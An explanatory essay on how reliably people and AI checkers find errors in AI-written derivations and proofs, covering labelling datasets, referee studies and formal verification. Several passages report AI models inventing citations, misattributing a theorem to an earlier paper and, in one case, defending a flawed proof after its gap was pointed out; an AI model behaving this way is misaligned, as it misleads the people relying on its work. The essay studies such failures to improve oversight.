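ReasonDiag missed about a fifth of wrong sentences, and about seven in ten of its flags were false alarms. In 44% of the false alarms, it flagged a step because it had misjudged an earlier one that the step depended on. A reader could dismiss a whole group of these by checking the earlier step, which takes less work than checking each flag separately. Performance also varied a lot between chains. The lowest share of correct flags in any chain was 5%, and the lowest share of errors found was half.

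Sixteen people then used the system on two flawed chains and discussed it in interviews. On average, they rated its help in locating wrong steps 6.25 out of 7. Chen and colleagues conclude that the system works better than reading the plain text, but nobody in the interviews read a plain version for comparison. The ratings also measure satisfaction rather than the number of errors found. Several participants found the diagram hard to read when many steps were connected. One said working out why a flagged step was wrong still took a fair amount of reasoning.

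### Errors that nobody flags

A reader with an assistant may check only the steps it flags and miss errors in the others. ReasonDiag left at least one wrong sentence unflagged in 10 of the 13 chains. A reader who trusted the unflagged steps would have accepted an error in each of those 10 chains, though some of these errors may not have affected the answer.

The experiments with critics give some evidence that people rely on critics this way. McAleese's contractors often kept or deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own, and the reviews they wrote with the critic were no more complete than the critic's alone. If the contractors had searched as thoroughly as they did when working alone, and had tended to find different bugs from the critic, the combined reviews should have been more complete.

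Saunders's results point in the same direction. Assisted readers reported about 50% more flaws in total than unassisted readers, and they took about as many from the model as unassisted readers found. This implies that they wrote roughly half as many objections of their own as unassisted readers did. But the model may already have listed the flaws they would have found, so neither result proves that people stopped looking.

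But unaided readers may miss even more. In both Saunders's and McAleese's experiments, people with help found more problems overall than unaided readers, even if the help made them less thorough elsewhere.

Whether this holds for derivations depends on the reader's skill. Suppose an assistant flags 80% of wrong steps, and a reader looks only at the flagged steps and recognises 90% of the real errors among them. The reader then catches 72% of all errors. If the reader also catches 30% of the errors the assistant missed, the total is 78%.

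| Reader's detection rate without help | Checking only flagged steps | Also catching 30% of unflagged errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, typical of spreadsheet inspectors | 72% | 78% |
| 90%, a careful expert on a short text | 72% | 78% |

The assistant helps the first reader but hurts the second. The expert would do better to read the whole derivation before looking at the flags, and then use them as a second opinion. This takes longer, but it keeps the flags from determining where the expert looks. Mathematicians who use automated referees on research papers could do the same.

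The table assumes that readers can recognise a real error once someone points to it. Recognising an error will often be easier than finding one, as Castillo-Ramirez's experience with published papers suggests. But a reader who doesn't understand the subject may be unable to tell a real error from one of ReasonDiag's many false alarms. After enough false alarms, even a competent reader might start dismissing flags too quickly.

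By showing the structure of an argument, a good interface can also help people find errors it hasn't flagged. One of ReasonDiag's users, a doctoral student in machine learning, examined a reasoning chain about baseball statistics. He asked the system to show the most influential steps and noticed a group with no connection to the final answer. Those steps began to consider a player, Roy White, but the chain then dropped him without making the necessary comparison.

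To test whether flagging one error draws readers' attention away from others, researchers could plant two errors in each derivation and flag only one. If it does, readers who see the flag should catch the unflagged error less often than readers who see no flags. Some derivations should also have no errors but a few false flags, to measure how often readers accept a problem that the assistant invented.

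## What expert step-by-step labelling shows

Step-level labelling means marking each step of a solution as right or wrong instead of marking only the final answer. AI developers pay people for these labels, which they use to train and test automatic checkers. The labels also show how trained readers handle mistakes that models made on their own, often in much harder mathematics than in the experiments with planted errors. Nobody knows for certain where those mistakes are, so the labels can show how often qualified readers working separately reach the same verdict and name the same step, but not what share of the mistakes they find.

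### Labelling up to the first error

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes PRM800K, an early OpenAI dataset with about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to school competition problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was acceptable but made none, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. In the project's main phase, they stopped at the first negative step.

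The labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers did not want to steer them towards one method. About 87% of the solutions in the main phase ended in a wrong answer. The researchers had deliberately chosen most of these, picking the wrong-answer solutions that their automatic checker rated most highly. A labeller therefore usually knew that a solution contained an error, so the project mostly tested how well labellers could locate errors.

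To join the main phase, a labeller had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Most labellers may have scored higher. For each question, the researchers had marked the steps that a labeller could reasonably call wrong, so there could be more than one acceptable answer. The team also kept testing labellers during the project and removed those whose work quality fell too far.

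Projects define the first error differently. Annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) looked for the first "significant" error, as defined earlier by Uesato and colleagues. This is a step with wrong reasoning, or one that makes the correct solution unreachable unless someone revises that step. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues asked for the earliest error of any kind, including a missing justification if it affected the solution's validity.

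### Agreement on harder problems

Zheng's team recruited people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, who had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. These annotators still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, which slowed their work and lowered its quality. The team then gave them reference solutions, but told them to keep checking the AI solution step by step.

Three annotators labelled each solution with its first wrong step or "no error". If they disagreed, the team added a fourth annotator, and then a fifth if needed, until three gave the same label. The team discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed, which removed about 30% of solutions. The table shows how many annotators the rest needed.

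| Problem set | Flawed: first three agreed | Flawed: needed a fourth | Flawed: needed a fifth | Sound: first three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school (GSM8K) | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| School competitions (MATH) | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% |
| Olympiad (OlympiadBench) | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% | 85.0% |
| Olympiad (Omni-MATH) | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 80.1% |

Annotators agreed less on harder problems, whether the solution was flawed or sound. Agreement was higher on sound solutions, where annotators only had to say that there was no error. On flawed ones they had to name the same step out of five to nine, so the higher agreement doesn't show that people judge sound work better.

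The table leaves out the discarded solutions, which makes agreement look better than it was. The first three annotators agreed on about 66% of the solutions the team kept. If the team discarded 30% of solutions because annotators disagreed, the first three agreed on only about 46% of the solutions they read.

Some flawed Omni-MATH solutions divided almost any group of readers, while others caused little trouble. If disagreements came only from random lapses of attention, every annotator would have the same chance of giving the final label on every flawed solution. A chance of 82% would fit the shares of solutions settled by the first three annotators and by the fourth. The fifth annotator should then have settled about a third as many solutions as the fourth, but actually settled slightly more than the fourth. A solution could be divisive because its error is hard to see, or because people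 who see the error place it at different steps.

### Errors behind a right answer

A wrong final answer warns an annotator that there is a mistake somewhere, but a right one gives no such clue. ProcessBench began with equal numbers of each, and the annotators found errors in 521 of the 1,700 solutions with right answers:

| Problem set | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 of 200 |
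| MATH | 94 of 500 |
| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 |
| Omni-MATH | 259 of 500 |

These 521 solutions are the best test of detection in ProcessBench, because the mistake was visible only in the steps. The published agreement figures combine them with the flawed solutions that had wrong answers, so it isn't clear how much harder these 521 were to judge.

Harder mathematics probably explains some of the fall in agreement from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, but two other differences may also contribute. A third of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions had a right final answer, compared with 3% of the flawed GSM8K solutions, and a right answer gives labellers no clue that a step is wrong. The flawed Omni-MATH solutions were also longer, averaging 8.6 steps instead of 5.3, which left more room to disagree about which step was wrong.

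If annotators accept a flawed solution that reaches the right answer, nothing reveals their mistake. The 259 in the last row would be too low if this happened often, and too high if annotators often objected to harmless gaps.

### Agreeing that a proof fails, but not where

In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement about whether there is an error separately from disagreement about where it is, which the ProcessBench figures don't do. The team had trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, on textbook proofs and other data, and wanted to know how far they could trust the AI checker that scored its output. The solutions came from the original model and its retrained versions. The problems were university textbook exercises in six subjects, including topology and probability, and most asked for a proof.

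One annotator labelled 600 solutions, and a second independently labelled 180 of them. Annotators needed a doctorate in mathematics or comparable qualifications. They had a reference solution but could not see the AI checker's verdicts or which model had written the proof. They were told to accept valid alternative methods and to ignore defects of style or notation that did not affect validity.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
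|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on validity | 89.4% | 84.9–93.1% |
| Cohen's kappa for the verdict | 0.77 | 0.69–0.84 |
| Same first error step | 52.8% | 43.2–62.1% |
| First error within one step | 76.9% | 68.5–84.1% |

The last two rows cover only the proofs that both annotators rejected, probably about 100 of the 180. On these proofs, the two qualified annotators were almost as likely to blame different steps as the same one.

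These figures also limit how accurate the annotators can have been. When two annotators give opposite verdicts, one of them is wrong, so 89.4% agreement means their average accuracy was at most about 95%. Similarly, if each rejected proof has exactly one first error step, the annotators named it at most 76% of the time on average. Their real accuracy could be lower, because two people can agree and both be wrong.

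Coming within one step may be a weak standard. If a proof had no numbered steps, the software divided it at blank lines, so one step could be a long paragraph. In short proofs, two people can also come this close by chance. If each picked a step at random in a six-step proof, they would be within one step of each other 44% of the time.

### Missed errors and different conventions

When both of Fang's annotators rejected a proof, they named neighbouring steps 24% of the time and steps at least two apart 23%. Some of these differences must come from one annotator missing an error. Others probably come from both describing the same fault but attaching it to different steps.

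Disagreement between readers is easiest to explain when they place the error in neighbouring steps. If step 5 uses a fact that step 4 should have proved, one reader may mark step 4 as wrong because the proof is missing there, while another may mark step 5 because it relies on the unproved fact.

Labellers' answers can be much further apart when the error is an omission. Pandit and colleagues point out in their instructions for Hard2Verify, the set of competition solutions, that a missing case has no line of its own to mark. They tell labellers to mark the last step of the proof if the whole argument misses a case, or the step that states an intermediate result if the gap is in its derivation. Without this rule, a reader of a long proof might mark the place where the case should have appeared, many steps before the end.

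Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts label 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. AI proofs often contain minor slips before the flaw that invalidates them, so the experts recorded both the first fatal error and any earlier errors that a minor correction would repair.

One example is a proof that, among curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 uses the wrong sign convention for a curve's normal vector, which is easy to fix. The proof then shows that any shortest curve would have to be a circle, and step 9 concludes that the circle is the shortest. This doesn't follow, because the proof hasn't shown that a shortest curve exists. An annotator looking for the earliest error of any kind would answer step 5, and one looking for the first fatal error would answer step 9, even if they agreed about every line of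 the proof.

Fang's annotators had to name the first *substantive* error, which should have excluded most slips like the one in step 5. They still had to decide what was substantive, and mathematicians disagree about that even when reading human proofs. But differing conventions about which line to mark can't explain all the disagreement. ProcessBench's annotators hesitated because they were unsure of the mathematics, not of which line to mark. When one of Fang's annotators named a much later step than the other, the one who chose the later step had often accepted a line the other considered wrong.

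Under Fang's protocol, opposite verdicts went to a third expert, but nobody had to resolve disagreements about which step contained the error. Annotators were asked to classify each error and write a short justification, so comparing the justifications would show how often two people had described the same fault. Researchers could also show each annotator the step the other had named and ask whether they had overlooked a problem there, much as Inglis and colleagues did with their calculus argument.

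Until someone does this, 52.8% is best treated as a lower limit on how often two experts find the same fault. Anyone who asks an expert to check a derivation should also ask what the fault is, since a step number alone may be misleading.

### The cost of a reliable label

Labelling Hard2Verify's 200 solutions took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours each. The first grading took 90 minutes per solution, which leaves about an hour for the three rounds of review combined.

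The solutions contained 1,860 steps, so each step took about 16 minutes of expert time on average. At that rate, a 100-step derivation would take about 27 hours to label. Steps in Olympiad proofs can be dense, and simpler ones would go faster. By comparison, the undergraduates in Zhou and colleagues' experiment spent about a minute on a whole solution.

Annotators spent the time checking the arguments as well as reading them. Where a solution used the phrase "follows similarly" for a second case, they had to verify that it did follow, and where a solution cited a theorem, they had to check that all the theorem's conditions held. In one solution, Claude Sonnet 4 split an argument into cases and omitted the case where a certain whole number was even and a remainder was small. The annotators caught the omission, but an automatic checker accepted the step.

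GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three leading models of 2025, wrote the solutions. The annotators marked 58% of the steps correct, but the published scores imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely right. Current models are much stronger, so these rates are a poor guide to how often they make mistakes.

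All three models tended to start well and go wrong after a few steps. Some of this pattern comes from the marking rule. Pandit's team counted any step that built on an error as wrong, so one early mistake could make most of the later steps count as wrong too. ProcessBench avoids this by counting only the first error, and many of its errors also came early. They fell largely in the first four steps in the two easier sets, and between the second and sixth steps in the two harder ones. A reader who checks the early steps less carefully than the later ones could easily miss the first error.

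These solutions averaged only five to nine steps, so they can't show where errors tend to fall in a derivation of several hundred.

### The help that annotators had

Most of these annotators had material that an ordinary reader lacks, some of it from AI. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), five experts with experience of national or university-level competitions gave each of the 435 AI-written proofs in the ProofBench collection a score from 0 to 7. For the 41% of proofs that more than one expert scored, the scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The experts settled the remaining differences by discussion.

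The scores apply to whole proofs, so two experts can give similar scores without finding the same errors. The average score on the hardest contest was 1.26 out of 7, and when most scores are near the bottom of the scale, many pairs will be within a point of each other by chance.

The experts also worked from the same marking scheme for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written a third of the proofs, produced the schemes from reference solutions. The experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and high-quality. They could depart from a scheme when a proof used another valid method. If a scheme didn't deduct points for a missing case, two experts who followed it could agree on a score that was too high.

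Giving an AI grader the marking scheme can bring its scores closer to those of experts. In tests, OpenAI's o3 model scored within a point of the experts 49.5% of the time when given only the problem and the proof, 65.3% when also given a reference solution, and 76.5% when given the marking scheme as well. The scheme may have helped o3 find errors, or it may only have led o3 to award points for the same things as the experts, who used the same scheme.

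| Dataset | What annotators saw besides the AI solution | How the team handled disagreement or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Correct final answer | Test questions with a key |
| ProcessBench | Reference solution | Up to five annotators, then discard |
| Fang's proofs | Reference solution | Third expert for opposite verdicts |
| Hard2Verify | Official solution, software, internet, language models | Three rounds of review |
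| AdvancedMathBench | AI assessments and predicted first errors, sometimes an official solution | Discussion of uncertain cases |
| ProofBench | Reference solution and AI-written marking scheme | Discussion |

AI verdicts are the more worrying kind of help. Kong's annotators saw several AI assessments of each proof, including predictions of the first error step. They were told to rely on their own judgment rather than trust these by default, but people may still look first at the step a model flagged. McAleese and colleagues' contractors seem to have relied on their AI critic in a similar way.

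If several annotators follow the same wrong AI assessment, they will agree and the label will look reliable. AI checkers that make the same mistake will then score well against that label. Kong's team chose proofs on which an AI checker had given inconsistent verdicts, so annotators may often have seen conflicting assessments, which could have made them more careful. Hiding the AI assessments from a randomly chosen half of the annotators would show how much the assessments influenced the labels.

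Reference solutions are less likely to mislead, though they can make a valid but unfamiliar method look wrong. Their main effect is probably to make errors easier to find, because a reader can compare the derivation with the reference and notice a case that only one of them covers. Agreement among annotators who had a reference solution is therefore likely to overstate how well they would do without one. A user who asks a chatbot to derive something new has no reference solution, and neither do mathematicians who check an AI system's proof of an open problem.

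## How experts have fared with AI-written research mathematics

Since early 2026, mathematicians have been checking AI-written proofs of previously unpublished results. These proofs are longer and harder than anything in the experiments, but the evidence consists of individual cases. Because the errors were not planted, the record includes only those that someone noticed.

### The First Proof questions

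In *First Proof* (2026), eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had proved the answers but kept them encrypted for a week while anyone could try the questions on AI systems. Each answer was a full proof, so a human expert had to assess it.

As Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues explain in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), mathematicians discussed the entries on an online forum and reached an informal consensus. The organisers did not grade them. Liu reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that experts judged about five of the solutions by an internal OpenAI model correct. The developers of Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, released solutions to six of the ten questions, and a majority of assessors accepted each one.

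Counting by majority can hide disagreement. *RMA* (2026), a paper about AI agents for research mathematics, applies a stricter rule to the same questions. It counts a solution as correct only if every expert called it correct, and as inconclusive if the experts disagreed. Its totals are therefore not comparable with those from a majority count.

The people who posed the questions had also tried them on public models and described what went wrong. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sort these failures into four kinds:

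| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented source | Citing lemmas that do not exist |
| Unsupported premise | Introducing a false claim about two probability measures as "a fundamental result" |
| Different problem | Replacing the polynomials in the question with related ones |
| Pieces that may not fit | Smoothing a surface correctly near each corner without checking that the smoothed pieces match |

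A reader who only redid the calculations could miss all four. In the example of the unsupported premise, everything after the false claim followed correctly from it. The mathematician who posed the question about smoothing a surface called such gaps especially insidious because the proof looks complete.

### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

For a second set of ten questions, in June 2026, the First Proof organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems built by university teams, and obtained 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it, mostly during a two-day meeting at Harvard. The editors then reached these decisions:

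| Decision | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 |
| Minor revisions | 12 |
| Major revisions | 3 |
| Reject | 19 |

Mathematicians often disagree about whether a missing reason is an error, so the referees needed a rule for gaps. Abouzaid and colleagues told them to imagine a specialist repairing the gap, and to call the revision minor if they would trust the repair without checking it and major otherwise.

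The referees seem to have agreed about which proofs failed. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) later built a test set from the referees' reports. They left out the weakest system's solutions and kept only those on which all the referees agreed. Thirteen flawed solutions remained, the same number the editors had failed from the other three systems.

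The First Proof referees agreed more closely than the two annotators in Fang and colleagues' study of textbook proofs, who gave the same verdict 89% of the time. But the referees could ask each other to clarify mathematical points, and their comments show that at least some of them knew the human solution. They may also have found it easier to agree because many of the failed proofs had obvious faults.

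Referees found some of those faults with quick checks. One proof about four-dimensional boxes began with two false inequalities. A referee noticed that scaling the boxes by a factor of c would multiply the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so the inequalities could not hold at every size. In another attempt at the same problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

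Other errors took specialist knowledge to find. In an answer about random differential equations, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as true everywhere when it is true only almost everywhere, which left the main difficulty unsolved. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble pinpointing this error.

In a proof about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independent vectors), one system presented a crucial step as a known fact. It cited two sources for the step, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees spent a long time trying to fill the gap. They decided that the step was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and debated whether the solution needed major revisions or should be rejected.

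Referees repeatedly found that the AI systems had covered routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. This differs from the earlier finding that incorrect AI proofs often fail at trivial steps. Both patterns probably occur, depending on the model and the problem, so readers who skim either the easy steps or the hard ones risk missing errors.

Even correct proofs could be hard to check. One referee rated a proof essentially flawless but found its technical arguments quite difficult to check line by line because they were so tangled and unmotivated.

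Barkallah and colleagues extracted 24 separate errors from the referees' reports on the 13 flawed solutions and tested whether an AI checker could find them. In a single run, the checker found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections matched an error a referee had reported. The researchers counted every other objection as a false alarm, on the untested assumption that the referees had missed nothing.

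### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written on 372 open problems. Even at one week per manuscript, one expert would need nearly 14 years to check them all. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The other results, more than 200, rested on ordinary written arguments.

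OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. By 10 October, another 14 had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues regard this as normal for research at the frontier of mathematics.

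The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but the true share with errors could be much higher. The figure includes only those in which somebody found a mistake within four days and OpenAI acted on it, so papers that nobody has read closely count as free of errors.

The withdrawals also show how an error can spread when AI-written papers build on one another. Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers asks whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. The 62-page manuscript on this problem depends on two other new results from the same release, so a reader would have to check those as well to know whether its theorem holds.

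### Mistakes that earlier reviews missed

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a reason to suspect that many more errors remain. They built OSVerify, a two-stage AI referee. One model looks for possible errors in the whole text, then in smaller and smaller parts. Another judges separately whether each suspected error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the result.

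The design assumes that confirming an error is easier than finding one. On solutions to First Proof questions, an open model scored 0.68 at separating valid solutions from invalid ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.90 at judging whether a particular suspected error was serious.

OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, all of which were presented as solving a central problem in their area. Human experts confirmed that the mistakes were real, and the main conclusions held after revision.

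OpenAI's internal models did the earlier review that missed these mistakes. Nie and colleagues mention no human review, so the case isn't evidence that people missed them too. They think the mistakes might have taken experts substantial effort to find, but did not test this.

This account comes from OSVerify's developers, including Liu, whose notes repeat it. The developers don't say how many of the tool's objections to these papers the experts rejected. If they rejected many, finding the real mistakes could have taken a lot of expert time.

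Liu and two collaborators used AI to prove the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review missed a mistake in an early draft. OSVerify found it and suggested fixes for the three places it affected.

If each of the 12 rounds had an independent 20% chance of catching the mistake, all 12 would miss it only about 7% of the time. So the rounds probably all tended to miss the same kind of error, or this error was very hard to see.

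OSVerify also misses errors. In tests that deliberately used weak models, it rejected 58% of the invalid solutions to First Proof questions when set to reject at most 5% of the valid ones. Stronger models would probably do better, but a paper that passes may still contain a serious error.

If two people check the same paper separately, we can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds four errors and the other finds three, and two of these are the same. The second person then found half of the first person's errors. If the second person's three errors are also about half of all the errors, the paper has about six. Together the two people found five, so about one remains.

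Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. It assumes that the two checkers find errors independently, which they usually don't, so it will tend to underestimate the total number of errors. The estimate would still be more informative than a list of known corrections. The First Proof organisers have published all the referees' reports, so the method could be tried on the June solutions.

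### A flaw that a person had to point out

To test how well AI models check human-written proofs, the economist Alexis Akira Toda gave several models four published papers, each containing an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct (*Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, 2026). The main test was a 1985 paper by Jean Tirole, who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Researchers had cited the paper more than 2,000 times, but the published correction did not appear until May 2026.

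The faulty proof shows that one quantity shrinks to zero and concludes that the interest rate must settle at a particular value. It doesn't rule out the interest rate growing without limit while capital shrinks to zero. The error is an omission, and nothing on the page contradicts the conclusion.

Every model initially called the result correct or essentially correct. Gemini 3.5 Flash continued to argue for the proof even after Toda described the missing case, and acknowledged the error only when shown the published correction. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, by contrast, acknowledged that the step was unjustified when Toda asked why the interest rate had to settle, and after several more prompts it produced a counterexample with a complete proof. Toda had turned off its web search and memory, and the counterexample differed from the published one.

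According to the abstract, no model found a true error without substantial human guidance, but one of Toda's other tests seems to contradict this. When ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was asked to check a 1992 paper, it found the error on the first prompt and gave a counterexample and a correct proof, which Toda considered more elegant than the published correction. The correction was published in 2023, so the model may have seen it in training.

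Toda ran these tests in May and June 2026, and newer models may do better. All four papers contained errors, so the tests can't show how often a model would accept a mistaken objection to a sound proof. The results suggest that when someone checks a long derivation with a model, a first reply of "the proof is correct" is weak evidence, and that it helps to ask about specific steps. But the reader has to know which step to ask about, and Toda already knew where the flaw was.

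### What is left to check after a formal proof

Formal proof removes much of this difficulty. If a proof in Lean contains an invalid step, the checking program rejects it, however long the proof is and however plausible the step looks. People still have to check that the formal statement means what its author intended.

For a specialist who knows Lean, carefully reading a theorem's formal statement can be a far smaller job than reading its proof. In one of OpenAI's October manuscripts, the model proved in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in a certain region. According to Leech and colleagues, the formal statement takes up nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function from Lean's mathematical library.

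But a formal statement can be true without matching the original problem. The task in the earlier calculus problem was to find the largest value of x³ − 3x between −2 and 3. If someone wrote the formal statement as "2 is the largest value at any point in the interval where the derivative is zero", Lean would accept a proof of it, because it is true. But the answer to the original problem is 18, at the endpoint x = 3, and the endpoints are now missing from the statement rather than from the proof.

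*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) shows that experts make such mistakes. Over ten months, a team that included people with expertise in a range of fields and experience with Lean wrote the main results of 50 recent papers from this leading journal in Lean by hand, without proofs. The team reviewed every statement in depth, then ran three AI audits on each and checked the findings.

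| Outcome of the AI audits | Statements |
|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
| Assumption missing from the published paper | 7 |
| Mistake in the team's formal statement | 11 |

More than a fifth of the statements that people had written and reviewed were wrong. The team fixed them all before releasing the dataset, and nobody has found another since. But 36 of the 50 statements came from papers whose results the researchers considered easiest to state in Lean, so mistakes may be more common for results that are harder to state.

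The seven problems in the published papers were mostly trivial. One theorem gives an upper limit that involves the logarithm of a number ℓ, but the paper omits the condition that ℓ must be at least 2. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is zero and so is the limit, but the quantity it limits is positive, so the theorem fails. A formal statement has to include the condition, but a specialist would supply it without thinking, which may be why nobody had objected.

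Trying to prove a formal statement can expose some mistakes. By 2 October, people using AI systems had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements, so those 40 are true. But proving a statement doesn't show whether it is weaker than its author intended, as in the calculus example.

As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. Liu also reports a dispute about OpenAI's September proof on the equations of fluid flow, which has a Lean version of about 230,000 lines. The dispute is over whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

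### The dispute over human checking

Mathematicians disagree about how much people should read once a computer has checked a proof. The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a classic argument for human reading in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, explain it to each other and use the result, finding errors along the way. Formal proofs about computer programs, they said, could not earn trust this way because they were too long and dull for anyone to give them such attention.

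Human attention is even scarcer now that AI systems can write hundreds of papers at once. Nie and colleagues cite the mathematician Henry Cohn's warning that people who produce AI-written solutions without checking them can shift a lot of work onto other researchers.

Supporters of machine checking can reply that a formal proof can be reliable even if nobody reads it. Lean uses a small, trusted core program to check every line by the same rules. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 came as a Lean file of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. Reading the file at one line per second would take more than six months without a break, so it would be impractical to require people to read every step before accepting the theorem.

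This is a strong reply for the steps, because no experimental or field evidence suggests that human readers could match a proof checker at finding invalid ones. But people still have to read the definitions and the final statement, and the mistakes in the Annals dataset suggest that they need help even with that.

Many mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. Abouzaid and colleagues write that finding the right concepts and conjectures is at least as important as proving the conjectures. One of their referees said a correct AI proof followed the same strategy as the human one but "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Such a proof shows that the theorem is true but gives other mathematicians less to use in their own work.

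People often check AI-written proofs both by computer and by reading them. After Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, others verified it by computer within a day, and the mathematician Terence Tao wrote an explanation. In August, Alpöge posted a 108-page AI-written construction that answers a question from 1947 about the six-dimensional sphere. One mathematician then wrote a self-contained exposition, and another formalised the proof in Lean. Even with the formal proof, experts were still scrutinising the construction in November, according to Liu.

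Some of the disagreement is about what people want from a proof. Someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can rely on a formal proof and a carefully checked statement. Reusing part of the argument takes more care, because the formal proof guarantees the theorem but not every sentence of the accompanying paper. The 11 OpenAI preprints contained real mistakes even though their main conclusions survived. Formal proofs of those conclusions could have left the mistakes in the text, where they might mislead anyone who borrowed a lemma.
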